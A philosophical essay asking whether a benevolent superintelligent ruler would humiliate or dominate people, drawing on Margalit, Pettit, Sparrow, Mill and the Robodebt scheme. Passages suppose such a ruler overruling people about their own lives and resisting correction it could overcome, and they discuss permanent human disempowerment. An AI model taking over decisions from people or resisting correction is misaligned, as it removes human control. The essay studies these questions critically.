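Help can humiliate people if they must first show that they deserve it. Jonathan Wolff argues this in "Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos" (1998). He considers a welfare system designed to be perfectly fair, which supports people who can't find work but not people who don't want it. When jobs are plentiful, an unemployed man must convince officials that he has tried to find work and that nobody wants what he can do. To get the money, he has to show that he is a failure, and he may have to admit it to himself for the first time. Wolff calls this "shameful revelation". A fairer system requires more information about applicants, so it can do more damage to their self-respect.

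Such inquiries also express distrust. *Trust in the Decent Society*, from the Vienna research institute IWM, claims that distrust creates humiliation and that a society is more decent if people trust one another's word.

Elizabeth Anderson's "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999) criticizes the view that justice consists in compensating people for bad luck, including bad luck in their talents and looks. She objects that such compensation would insult the people it helped. She imagines a "State Equality Board" that sends letters with its cheques, telling the disabled that their lives are less worth living than other people's, the untalented that nobody values the little they have to offer, and the ugly that nobody wants their company. Some of these statements could be true, but that hardly makes them less insulting. Anderson argues that aid given on these grounds expresses pity, which compares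 the recipient with the giver, whereas compassion is concerned only with the suffering.

A superintelligence could remove much of this humiliation. In a world of plenty it would not need means tests, and nobody would have to queue or deal with a clerk who despised them. Even if it had to ration something, it would already know who needed what, so Wolff's unemployed man would not have to describe his failures to anyone.

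However, the ruler would know about those failures anyway, as well as many that no welfare office would have asked about. It might know how much the man drinks, how little talent he has, and that his wife is thinking of leaving him. Sennett's mother was a social worker, and his book suggests that the stiff jargon of her profession could be a kind of tact. Social workers knew how much power they had over their clients and tried not to enter too easily into their clients' lives. The ruler could be tactful too, but its tact would protect the man less than ignorance would, because he would know that it already knew everything about him.

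Help tailored to one person can reveal the difficulty it is meant to address. Suppose the ruler notices that one resident can barely read and starts sending her spoken messages, while everyone else still gets letters. Her neighbours will soon guess why. The ruler could avoid this by sending everyone spoken messages, which would slightly inconvenience the rest. It would often have to choose between help that suits each person and help that singles nobody out. The more it knew about people, the more good it would give up by treating them alike.

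Explanations raise a similar problem. It seemed more respectful for the ruler to give its reasons for cancelling the dam than to give none. But suppose it keeps a man off the valley's rescue team because it correctly predicts that he will panic. Telling him so would be like sending him one of Anderson's letters, but not telling him would mean deciding that he can't bear the truth. Perhaps it should tell him if he asks, as a considerate friend would.

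### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated the government's suspicion of welfare recipients. According to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Department of Human Services proposed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11, and the government began it in 2015 as a budget measure. Previously, a computer compared welfare records with tax records and found about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, of which staff investigated about 20,000. The automated system that replaced this process in 2016 could issue 20,000 debt notices a week.

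The scheme relied on income averaging. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods, so the system divided the recorded income evenly among the fortnights in each period. Averaging is accurate for people with steady incomes, but they are the least likely to need unemployment benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the second half. The system would spread her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each, including those in which she claimed benefits. She could then receive a demand to repay money she had been entitled to.

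She then had to prove that she did not owe the money, whereas previously the agency had to verify the debt. The notices did not explain how the system had calculated the debts. Some debts were so old that the tax office no longer expected people to have the records, and some people had to start paying while still contesting the claim. A Senate inquiry found that the scheme had disempowered people and caused them trauma, stress and shame. It also pointed out that the harder it was for people to prove their real income, the more money the department recovered.

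The government persisted through heavy public criticism until November 2019, when it accepted in court that raising debts in this way was unlawful. Broker Daily's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government had by then raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce the averaged debts to zero. The following year, the Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$1.87 billion, most of it repayments and cancelled debts.

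The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*) and found that it had made many people feel like criminals. In a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times's *Report* (2023), Holmes described income averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable" and remarked on how little interest there seemed to have been in whether the scheme was legal. Government lawyers had advised before it began that it did not comply with the legislation. The report made 57 recommendations, and a sealed chapter referred individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. In March 2026 Australia's anti-corruption commission found that two former public servants had engaged in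 serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison.

SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported that Holmes recommended raising welfare payments instead of setting up a further compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex. One welfare group replied that the victims still needed compensation, and lawyers for the class action later said they would seek more compensation. Higher welfare payments would not be aimed specifically at the people the government had wronged, but an individual scheme might have required those people to document their distress after they had already spent years producing documents.

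Robodebt shows that an institution can humiliate people without any hostile official dealing with them. A computer with no opinion of the woman produced her notice. She still had a sound reason to consider her self-respect injured, because a public authority had presumed that she owed it money, refused to take her word and left her to disprove the debt with old payslips. However, people designed the scheme and defended it for years, so it does not show that a machine could humiliate anyone by itself.

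Robodebt shows even less about a ruler that makes no such errors. A superintelligence would know what the woman had earned each fortnight and would never have sent the notice. If she really had been overpaid, a letter that explained the debt and let her repay it slowly would not humiliate her, but one that called her a cheat over an honest mistake probably would, even if the sum was correct. We can't confirm this from Robodebt, because its victims suffered the false debts and the insulting presumption together.

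They also had the advantage of being right, as a court and a royal commission eventually found. The ruler's subjects would lack that advantage, because anyone who disputed the ruler's perfect records would be mistaken. The woman would never again have to prove her honesty, but the ruler would also have no need to take her word for anything.

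## Is a permanent ruler humiliating even when it is kind?

Even if the ruler learned to help people without pitying them, exposing their failures or carrying them out of their houses, it would still be in charge a hundred years from now. Anarchists would say that this is humiliating in itself.

### The anarchist's complaint

Margalit compares anarchists, who claim that nothing could ever justify political power, with sceptics, who claim that no belief ever amounts to knowledge. He calls the anarchist's claim a null hypothesis, the scientists' term for the claim that there is nothing to explain. Under this hypothesis, no society with lasting institutions can be decent. Margalit put the argument for it together himself and does not attribute it to any particular thinker.

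The argument starts from a version of the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy". Wherever there are institutions, some people rule and others are their subjects, and much the same people rule in one institution after another. Rulers can force their subjects to act against their own priorities. This humiliates the subjects, because people express their autonomy through their priorities. Even if the rulers never use force, their subjects are humiliated because they live at the mercy of people who could use it.

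Some anarchists go further and hold that each person is sovereign over his or her own affairs, and that an elected parliament therefore humiliates people just as a king does. Margalit compares this to how states treat each other's sovereignty. Israel and Syria used to send aircraft to make a deafening noise over each other's cities, and people saw this as humiliating the other country. On this view kindness makes little difference, because aircraft that came uninvited to drop food parcels would also violate the country's airspace.

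Margalit replies to the anarchist that he doubts every loss of autonomy humiliates. This reply works as well for a superintelligence as for a town council. A driver who has to stop at a red light has no sound reason to consider his self-respect injured, whoever programmed the light. But the reply addresses only particular losses of autonomy, and the anarchist also objects to living at anyone's mercy.

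Margalit also doubts the iron law, with good reason in human societies. Ministers lose elections, judges have to obey the traffic police, and somebody from the valley might grow up to run the dam inspectorate. Under a superintelligent ruler the law would be true, because the same ruler would control the dams, the schools and the hospitals, and no human would ever take a turn at its job. But no human would have risen above the rest either. Margalit describes the anarchist ideal as an aristocracy that includes everyone, whereas this ruler would make everyone a commoner. That may be easier to bear than ranking below other humans, but it does not answer an objection to being ruled.

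### Referee or player

Liberals think of the state as something like a football referee, who can send a player off without humiliating him. Anarchists, like Marxists, think the state is one of the players. In Margalit's account, anarchists also argue that amateur football is a poor model for government, because people choose to play, the game has one purpose, and it is fairly separate from the institutions that run the rest of their lives.

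Human officials always have a stake in their decisions, like a player refereeing his own game. They have careers and relatives, and they own houses whose value depends on where a new road goes. A benevolent superintelligence would want nothing for itself, so in this respect it would be a better referee than any government has been.

But impartiality is only part of what makes referees harmless. Players can also walk off the pitch, and the referee has no power over them after the match. He doesn't write the rules or choose the tactics. A referee who abandons a match because of lightning is doing his job, and a superintelligence that cancels a dam that would kill 300 people seems to be doing much the same. If the referee also picked both teams and told every player where to run, because he knew what would produce the best football, he would be more like the manager of both sides. The players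 might play beautifully, but it would be hard to say they were playing their own game. So a superintelligence that only stopped disasters would be much more like a referee than one that also planned people's lives.

### When people cannot do without a ruler

Margalit's main reply to the anarchists is that nothing human life requires can humiliate human beings. This reply does not apply to a superintelligent ruler as long as people can manage without one. But living without one might become deadly, and the reply could then apply.

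*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) describes two futures in which human beings use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves and become decadent and fearful. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack every alien civilization that might threaten them. In the first future, the superintelligence can't act against their interests, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the superintelligence dominates people in it. A less exotic case would be a world where anyone could make a lethal virus at home.

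An argument from catastrophe supports rule only while the catastrophe threatens. Margalit's anarchists objected to *lasting* institutions, not to ones that people set up for the occasion, as Rome did when it appointed a dictator. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that the Senate could appoint one for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the post, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. The paper argues that such appointments succeeded because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans and faced consequences if he stayed on. A superintelligence would be much more capable than the people it ruled and would not face such consequences. So a catastrophe might require a ruler that people could never afterwards remove, while the argument from catastrophe was meant to justify only temporary rule.

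It also matters who caused the danger. If a few companies had built the machines that made the world unsafe without a ruler, people would depend on the ruler because of what those companies had done. Margalit allows that conditions of life can humiliate when they result from human acts. This dependence could therefore be humiliating even if the ruler were as blameless as a nurse who washes a man whose back someone else broke.

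A ruler can also become necessary more slowly, just by being good at its job. Some anarchists admit that only small, simple communes could manage without governing institutions. Margalit replies that the conditions of a dignified life depend on the society and the period, so people used to modern comforts would find the poverty of a commune degrading. By the same reasoning, after two generations of the ruler's medicine, people would find it degrading to return to human doctors and watch children die of diseases the ruler could cure. But becoming necessary in this way doesn't seem enough to justify the ruler's power. A moneylender who has kept a family in debt for years can't excuse his hold over them by saying, even truthfully, that they couldn't get by without him.

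The philosopher Philip Pettit excuses the state on a different ground. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, he accepts that nobody today can escape living under some state. But he argues that states do not dominate people merely by existing, because the worldwide system of states is the unintended result of many independent actions, and no agent keeps it going. A superintelligent ruler might also arise unintentionally, for instance from a race between companies that each feared the others. Once it existed, however, the ruler would be an agent keeping itself in power, and unlike the system of states, it could resign.

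### The kind master

So Margalit's replies work less well for a superintelligent ruler than for ordinary governments, and the anarchist's complaint about living at somebody's mercy is still unanswered. Pettit has turned a similar complaint into a theory of freedom that does not rule out all government. He calls it republican, after ancient Rome, and explains it by comparing three views of what makes a choice free.

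Thomas Hobbes thought people were free if nothing stopped them from doing what they wanted. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin thought freedom required every door to be open, including those a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut a door whenever he liked. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, people go through only because he lets them. This is why Roman republicans thought the slave of a kindly master was still unfree. Pettit's modern example is a worker whose employer could sack her for her political opinions but has never considered it.

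One person *interferes* with another's choice by removing, penalizing or misrepresenting one of the options. He *dominates* the other person if he has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Pettit does not think every such power matters equally. He thinks people need protection in their basic liberties, such as speaking their minds, moving house and changing jobs. They have enough protection if they pass what he calls the eyeball test, which means they can look anyone in the eye without having good reason to be afraid or deferential because of that person's power to interfere.

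Like Margalit's definition of humiliation, the test concerns the reasons people have for fear or deference, not how they behave. A timid person may pass it while trembling if he has no good reason to be afraid. A slave who stares his master down still fails, because he has reason to fear him. A valley resident who accepts the ruler's word on floods because the ruler is always right defers to its knowledge, which does not count against her freedom. But she fails the test if she praises the ruler's wisdom because it decides where her son will go to school.

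Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this theory to a superintelligence that wishes people well. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, the computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. A government's power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". It must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and they must be able to stop it when they are not convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Nobody could stop a superintelligence, however patiently it justified itself. Sparrow expects that people would come to pander to it, as dogs and cats do to the people who feed them.

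Sparrow's subject is freedom, and a threat to freedom is not necessarily humiliating. Margalit's tiger gives people good reason for fear without humiliating them. The need for deference is closer to what Margalit meant by humiliation. Someone who has to stay in a master's favour must be ready to hide or adjust her judgement on matters that are hers to decide. That seems a sound reason to consider her self-respect injured, even if the master is pleasant.

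### Goodwill that cannot change

Pettit objects to the kind master because the master's subjects depend on his goodwill lasting. But suppose the ruler's designers have made it incapable of losing its goodwill.

Sparrow says that such a machine would still dominate people, because it could "eat" them if it wanted to. He thinks people would keep their freedom only if the machine's design made it incapable of ever wanting to, and he doubts that anyone could build such a machine or that it would count as an agent. But if the design did rule out the wish, "if it wanted to" would describe something that could not happen.

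The doubt about agency is weak. Luck points out that most people are incapable of genuinely wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are agents all the same. Philosophers also commonly hold that God cannot have immoral desires, and they don't conclude that God is not an agent. Luck uses God against Sparrow's main argument as well. God would have more power over people than any machine and nobody could overthrow him, so anyone who agrees with Sparrow should hope that God doesn't exist. (Some atheists do hope so, and for roughly this reason.)

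It is less clear what Pettit's view implies. He notes in his handbook chapter that people's ability to interfere with others varies with how psychologically congenial they find it. By that standard, a ruler that could not bear to harm anyone would have very little ability to do so, however strong it was. He also grants, in *Domination and Subordination*, that social norms and the wish for esteem may sometimes be enough to restrain the powerful without laws. These restraints work through what powerful people want, as goodwill designed into a ruler would.

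One difference is that other people control these restraints. If a rich man starts to bully his neighbours, they can stop inviting him to dinner, but they would have no similar way to restrain a ruler whose goodwill was built in.

A larger problem is that fixed goodwill limits the ruler's reasons for interfering but does not stop it from interfering. A ruler that can't wish the old fisherman any harm can still carry him up the hill, and will whenever it concludes that this would be best for him. Pettit, in a passage that Luck quotes, describes intervening on one's own interpretation of another person's interests as "an exemplar of domination". The fisherman has no reason to fear the ruler, but he still has reason to defer to it, because he can stay at home only if it agrees that he should. To change this, the designers would have to fix the ruler's restraint as well as its kindness, so that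 it could not bring itself to overrule him about his own house.

Luck would accept some domination. He thinks people should want as much freedom as they can have while somebody is still able to stop them for the right reasons, and he cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents need some unchecked power over their children to care for them well. He adds that he isn't treating adults as children and isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power. This is a fair answer to Sparrow's argument that people should not want such a ruler to exist, but it doesn't show that the ruler wouldn't humiliate them. A traveller may be right to accept a strip-search for a safe flight and still have reason to find it humiliating.

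### The people who could redesign it

A ruler's goodwill is fixed only if nobody can alter it. Suppose ten engineers know how to rewrite the ruler's values and have sworn never to do so. On Pettit's theory, they dominate everyone it rules, even if they keep their word until they die, because they have the power to restrict people's options by changing those values.

To dominate others, people must know that they have the power to interfere with them. Pettit distinguishes between it being possible *for* an agent to interfere and it being possible *that* some agent will come to have that power. Only the first is domination. Suppose a design flaw would let anyone who typed a certain sentence give the ruler new values, but nobody has noticed it. Nobody would be dominating the valley's residents through the flaw yet, though the residents would have every reason to want it fixed.

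One alternative is to give everyone the power of redesign. Kolodny and the philosopher Thomas Simpson have argued against Pettit that a people strong enough to control its government could also dominate any single citizen. Pettit replies that the people act as a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting and going to court, and that none of these plans lets them pick on one person. Similarly, drivers who follow the rules of the road jointly control whether there are collisions, but they have no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

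This works for ordinary voters, but not for voters who could rewrite a superintelligence's values by simple majority. The ruler would work out how to carry out whatever they voted for, so if most of the valley wanted the fisherman gone, they would only need to agree on that. People would therefore have to put some changes beyond the reach of an ordinary vote. Pettit recommends entrenching the basic liberties against majorities in this way, but here the ruler would presumably have to enforce the limits.

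A vote to switch the ruler off would not by itself give its subjects control. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* points out that a superintelligence that accepts correction accepts constraints it could overcome. If it does so only because it values being corrected, its subjects are like slaves whose master has given them the key to the gate but could change the lock. They would really control it only if it were built so that it could not resist, and the paper finds no demonstrated way to build a superintelligence this way.

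If nobody can alter the ruler's values and its designers are long dead, no human dominates anyone through it. But Pettit also requires that the people be able to amend the framework that governs them. A benevolent ruler whose values nobody could change would fail this requirement, like a constitution that has no amendment procedure and is interpreted and enforced by a single body.

### Pettit and Kolodny on this ruler

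The last part of *Domination and Subordination* is about how a state could govern people without dominating them. Pettit names three powers that such a state must not have. *Corralling* power is the power to keep people inside its borders. *Discriminatory* power is the power to treat some people differently from others in the same position. *Discretionary* power is the power to impose whatever laws it likes on everyone alike. People can deny a state the first two through constitutional limits, the rule of law and independent courts. Denying it the third requires elections and the freedom to challenge decisions.

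A superintelligence that governed the whole earth would have all three powers. It might let everyone travel freely, but it would rule everywhere they could go. It would probably treat like cases alike, though no court could make it do so if it changed its mind.

Pettit has a test for whether people control their state well enough. When a decision goes against them, such as one to build a prison near their homes, they should have good reason to think that it was just tough luck, and not necessarily a sign that the authorities were hostile or indifferent to them. A ruler with fixed goodwill could pass this test as well as any democracy. If the residents knew that its goodwill was permanent, they could be certain that it had not cancelled the dam out of spite or neglect. Pettit intends the test for systems of popular control and would not accept this result. He would have to say that the residents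 need a share in the decision as well as assurance about the ruler's attitude, but the test as he words it does not require that share.

Neither philosopher discusses a superintelligent ruler, but their theories have different implications for one. Kolodny holds that only natural persons can be anyone's superior, so on his account such a ruler would not by itself subordinate anyone. Pettit does not limit domination to natural persons. He defines an agent as any system that reliably pursues a goal across changing circumstances, guided by its picture of the world. A superintelligent ruler would clearly be an agent in this sense, whether or not it felt anything.

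Kolodny and Pettit would also disagree about a ruler that governed in secret. On Kolodny's account it would subordinate nobody, but Pettit thinks somebody can learn years later that she was dominated all along. Pettit's view fits Margalit's better on this point, since people can have a sound reason to consider themselves humiliated before they find out about it.

One of Kolodny's objections is stronger here than in any human case. He complains that republicans worry about "some counterfactual world" in which the master behaves badly, when they should focus on what actually happens. Pettit can answer that a human master's power is a fact about the actual world, and that the master could start behaving badly tomorrow. If the ruler really cannot behave badly, the second point no longer holds. Pettit would then have to argue from the ways a kind ruler still interferes, and from people's need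 for its permission where it does not.

The two theories also suggest different remedies. Pettit illustrates this with Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald has legal power over her. If her problem were only subordination, Pettit argues, it would be enough for Torvald to be entirely goodwilled and perhaps to regret having the power. Nora could even help herself by refusing to be impressed by him. A valley resident could stop thanking the ruler and treat its announcements like weather forecasts. This might help her self-respect. But she would still need the ruler's consent to build on the flood plain, and Pettit would say she was no freer than before.

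## Is exclusion from consequential decisions humiliating in itself?

Pettit's complaint about the kind master concerns what a ruler could do to the residents of the valley. The residents might also make a separate complaint, that they have no part in the ruler's decisions. A foreigner who retires to a well-run democracy may be as secure in her rights there as any citizen, but she has no vote on whether the town builds a dam. Few people would say that the town humiliates her, since she chose to move there and can presumably vote at home. The case of people who have no vote anywhere is less clear.

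### Three arguments

Groups without the vote have often argued from their **status**:

1. A society shows that it regards people as equal members partly by giving each of them a share in its consequential decisions.
2. If it shuts people out of those decisions, it marks them as second-class citizens.
3. An institution that marks people in this way gives them a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured.
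4. So exclusion from consequential decisions is humiliating.

Margalit would accept the premise about second-class citizens. Lukes lists second-class citizenship and systematic discrimination in civil rights among his examples of humiliation. Margalit also thinks official symbols directed against a minority can exclude it from "symbolic citizenship", and a vote is partly a symbol of this kind.

The argument from **control** relies on his idea that losing basic control is humiliating:

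1. Consequential decisions affect people's vital interests, such as whether they have water and where they may live.
2. People with no part in those decisions have no control over those interests.
3. To lose control over one's vital interests is humiliating.
4. So exclusion from consequential decisions is humiliating.

This argument doesn't compare anyone with anyone else. It would apply even to the only human being on an island that a machine governed.

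The argument from **voice** comes from Pettit's contribution to the 1997 debate about Margalit's book. Pettit (1997), in *Freedom with honor*, says that decent societies do not cast anyone as "less than fully adult or human". In passages that the blog post emptywheel's *Freedom And Equality* quotes, he explains that people are without honour when others cut them out of conversation, either by not letting them talk or by never treating them as worth hearing. Applied to decisions, his idea gives this argument:

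1. Adults settle matters that concern them all by giving one another reasons and listening to them.
2. Whoever decides such a matter without giving somebody a hearing treats that person as having no reasons worth hearing.
3. This treats the person as less than a full adult, which is humiliating.
4. So exclusion from consequential decisions is humiliating.

Pettit allows that people differ, topic by topic, in how far others think them worth listening to. The residents can therefore be hopeless at hydrology without losing their honour. They lose it if nothing they could ever say, on any topic, would earn them a hearing. (Pettit is writing about conversation with one's "fellows", and the ruler may not be one.)

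### Mill on degradation

John Stuart Mill uses something like all three arguments in chapter 8 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He writes that everyone "is degraded, whether aware of it or not", when other people take "unlimited power to regulate his destiny" without consulting him.

Like Margalit, Mill thinks that contented people can be degraded. But in this sentence he condemns only rule by *other people* who *take* power *without consulting* those they rule, and whose power is *unlimited*. The sentence therefore covers only some versions of the superintelligent ruler. It doesn't cover a ruler that isn't a person, one that the residents elected, one that hears everybody before it decides, or one that may decide only about dams.

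Some of Mill's reasons for a wide suffrage also lose their force under a benevolent superintelligence. He says that rulers, however honest, are usually too busy with pressing matters to think much about people they can safely ignore. A superintelligence would have time for everyone. He also says that men and women need political rights to avoid being misgoverned rather than to govern, but the thought experiment rules out misgovernment. Mill would have distrusted the thought experiment. An earlier chapter, reprinted in *Selections from Considerations on Representative Government*, opens with the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot, which he calls "a radical and most pernicious misconception".

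But Mill also thinks that exclusion is a personal injustice, whatever its consequences. People have a right to feel insulted at "being made a nobody". Merely having less say than others, he thinks, need not be insulting. He wanted educated people to have extra votes, and thought that only a fool would be offended that somebody else's opinion deserved more weight than his own. Still, people with less say must be able to understand the reasons for this and see that they are just, and the extra votes must never let the educated outvote everyone else combined. On this view, a superintelligence would insult residents if its opinion were the only one that counted, but not if it merely counted for far more than any one resident's.

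Mill's own exclusions are an awkward test of his principle. He would have denied the vote to people who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, to bankrupts who had not paid their debts, and to anyone who had received poor relief within about the last five years. He says a person who lives at the community's expense gives up his claim to equal rights with its other members. That rule would bar everyone in the valley from voting, since they all live on what the ruler provides. However, Mill excuses these exclusions because they are temporary and people can escape them by their own efforts. The residents could not escape theirs however hard they worked, so his excuse does not apply to them.

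### Excluding some people or everyone

If the ruler lets only the lower villages vote on local matters, the people of the upper villages have a clear complaint about their status, even if they are better off than their neighbours. If the ruler instead lets nobody vote, the upper villages have no more say than before, but they no longer have a lower status than their neighbours. Excluding everybody therefore seems to remove the insult, at least in some cases.

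Someone could reply that citizens have a status in relation to their government as well as to one another. *Citizenship and Dignity*, a chapter that starts from Immanuel Kant's account of the subject, says that the dignity of the citizen implies something about the general quality of the relation between government and governed. A government that ignored everybody equally could therefore offend against this dignity. But the chapter also distinguishes the dignity of the citizen from human dignity. Margalit's self-respect depends on being human, so a ruler might take away everyone's dignity as citizens without giving them reason to doubt their worth as human beings. The status argument would then need to show that losing dignity as a citizen injures human dignity. This is much easier to show when a society denies citizenship to a despised group than when nobody has it.

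### Colonial rule

Margalit considers colonial regimes' rejection of their subjects humiliating. These regimes are the closest historical parallel to the superintelligent ruler, because colonial officials often said that they governed for the good of people who could not yet govern themselves. Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, wrote in *On Liberty* that despotism was legitimate for governing "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. Even in the chapter on suffrage in *Considerations on Representative Government*, he says that people have a claim to a voice only if they are not "under positive tutelage".

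Colonial rule was rarely kind, and its claim that its subjects were unfit to govern themselves was mostly self-serving. Lukes quotes the poet Aimé Césaire on the millions of people it had "skillfully injected with fear, inferiority complexes, trepidation, servility". A defender of rule by a benevolent superintelligence could say that everything humiliating about colonial government came from cruelty, contempt and false beliefs, all of which the superintelligence lacks.

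To test this, imagine a conscientious district officer in a colony who is also an engineer. He respects the villagers and wants nothing from them. He correctly predicts that the dam they are planning will collapse, and he forbids it. The villagers can still point out that the gap in knowledge between engineers and voters is just as wide in his own country, where engineers advise elected councils instead of overruling them. This is a strong complaint about the lower status the empire gives the villagers, but the residents of the valley could not make it against a superintelligence that overruled everyone on earth on the same terms.

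The comparison with the officer's own country also counts against the ruler, though. People there thought an expert's knowledge was a good reason to listen to him, but they still made the decisions themselves. The ruler would apply to all human beings the reasoning that empires applied only to their subjects. If the empires' only mistake was to apply it selectively, their subjects should have been satisfied if it were applied to everyone. But independence movements demanded self-government, rather than the extension of colonial rule to Britain and France.

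Colonial government also humiliated people in a subtler way. Lukes discusses what W. E. B. Du Bois, writing about black Americans, called double consciousness, the "sense of always looking at one's self through the eyes of others". Lukes says that when a dominant group presents its own experience as everyone's, it commits an injustice by usurping its victims' point of view. A superintelligence could do this with the best intentions. If it always described the river as a flood risk and a source of electricity, and everybody deferred to its descriptions, the residents might lose the words for what else the river had been to them. A careful ruler could avoid this, and excluding people from decisions does not by itself require it.

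### One vote in sixty million

One objection to all three arguments is that most people decide almost nothing now. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election. For each state, they multiplied the probability that the winner would need its electoral votes by the probability that, in that case, its popular vote would be tied. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and 1 in 60 million for the average American voter.

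Estimates for the 2016 election were similar. *chance vote will decide election* (2016), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, puts the chance that one vote would decide the election at about 1 in a million where a vote mattered most, and 1 in 5 million in Maine. It gives voters in Wyoming and several other states essentially no chance of making a difference in the electoral college. If losing the chance to decide an election is humiliating, this should already apply to people in Wyoming, who lose most of that chance because of where they live.

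One reply is that a tiny chance of deciding an election can still be worth a lot. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord proves that, in a single-level election whose result is not a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than 1 in the number of voters. The proof assumes only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. The chance shrinks as the electorate grows, but the number of people affected grows too, so the expected benefit of a vote stays roughly the same. For example, if the better candidate would make each of 300 million people $100 better off, a 1 in 60 million chance of electing her is worth $500 to the country. This is a good argument for voting, but it does not explain why exclusion would be humiliating, because nobody is humiliated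 merely by losing a chance to do other people $500 worth of good.

A better reply is that voters decide things together. If the ruler gave each of the valley's 5,000 residents a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding alone whether to build the dam, each would be as likely to be decisive as the average American voter was in 2008. But the chance that any of them would decide would be only about 1 in 12,000, so the ruler would almost certainly get its way. In an ordinary election, each resident would also matter very little, but the residents together would always decide. Exclusion takes away people's place in a group that decides, and a chance of deciding alone can't replace that.

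If people needed individual control over every decision that affects their vital interests, every large democracy would humiliate its citizens. The argument from control is therefore plausible only if a share in joint control is enough to avoid humiliation. Exclusion removes that share, but the share is small, and a person who loses it loses much less than the destitute parents in Margalit's discussion of poverty.

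A vote also gives other people a reason to talk to the voter. Mill compares people without a vote to the audience in a courtroom, who can follow the case as closely as the jury even though the lawyers are addressing only the jury. Politicians who want a fisherman's vote have to find out what he thinks about the river, even if his vote never decides an election.

Two fishermen might both oppose every dam and lose every time, though the law bars only one of them from voting. The one with a vote can still try to win his neighbours over, and they have to count his vote. This difference matters as long as he has some chance of persuading them. If the farmers always vote together against the fishermen, on every subject and because they are fishermen, his vote gives him very little. He then has reason to complain about his status and his lack of control, although no law excludes him.

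### Courts, central banks and mandates

Voters don't decide everything, even where they have real power. Judges strike down popular laws, and central bankers set interest rates that affect who can buy a house and who loses a job. Few people think these institutions give citizens a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. So any argument that condemns every exclusion from consequential decisions must be flawed.

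The usual answer is that the people these institutions bind can reform them. The United States Congress created the Federal Reserve by an ordinary law and could abolish it by another. This is partly right, but reform can be very difficult. The European Central Bank's independence is set by treaties that member states can change only unanimously. A man in Athens who loses his job after the bank raises interest rates has almost no chance of changing its mandate. If the possibility of reform were all that mattered, the bank would humiliate him nearly as much as the ruler humiliates the residents, which seems wrong.

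The bank's narrow remit must matter too. It can raise the cost of the man's mortgage, but it can't decide where he lives or what his children learn, and he takes part in many decisions through other institutions. The bankers are also people like him, who have to defend their decisions to journalists and members of parliament. The ruler could resemble the bank in some of these respects. But if it decides everything of consequence and nobody can ever change this, the comparison with central banks no longer helps to defend it.

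Consent can also make a difference when the decisions are the same. Suppose the ruler cancels the same dam in two versions of the valley. In the first, the residents voted to leave decisions about dams to the ruler, and they can take the power back at the next election. In the second, the ruler took the power without asking. Mill's complaint about people who take power upon themselves does not apply to the first version, because the residents chose who would decide, like a patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate.

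The residents have to be able to withdraw the mandate in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of meaningful influence with no realistic way ever to restore it, and notes that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. If nobody in the valley had practised hydrology for fifty years, the residents would still have the right to take back the dams but could hardly use it. A permanent mandate given by their grandparents would be no better for the present residents than a seizure of power, since nobody would have asked them in either case.

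### Heard and overruled

The ruler could cancel the dam after refusing to hear the residents' objections or after answering each of them. The residents would lose the dam either way, but only the refusal would deny them a voice in Pettit's sense. Mill, too, asks only that a person's opinion be "counted at its worth, though not at more than its worth".

A superintelligence may learn nothing from the residents' opinion on whether a dam will collapse. A hearing on that question would then be a ritual, and such rituals can be insulting too. People who attend a public consultation about a road that planners have already decided to build often leave angrier than if nobody had invited them.

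However, whether to build a dam depends both on engineering and on how much risk the residents are willing to bear and what they want the river to be for. Residents can help answer those last two questions even if they can't do the calculations. A defender of the ruler could reply that it can predict their answers too, so it doesn't need to ask them.

If a husband always ordered for his wife in restaurants without asking her, many women in her position would object, and they would be right, even if he always ordered exactly what she would have chosen. He uses her tastes to predict what will please her, but she doesn't get to decide what she eats. Similarly, the ruler can predict the residents' objections without really hearing them. To hear them, it must treat their objections as claims that it has to answer, and change its decision when it has no good answer. Even a ruler that was never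 wrong about floods could lack a good answer to some objections.

People who have no say may look for other ways to get what they want. Pettit's essay cites Mary Wollstonecraft, who deplored the "sly tricks" and "cunning" she thought women resorted to because they depended on their husbands. Such tricks would not fool a superintelligence, though it might pretend out of kindness that they did.

### Losing influence without an act of exclusion

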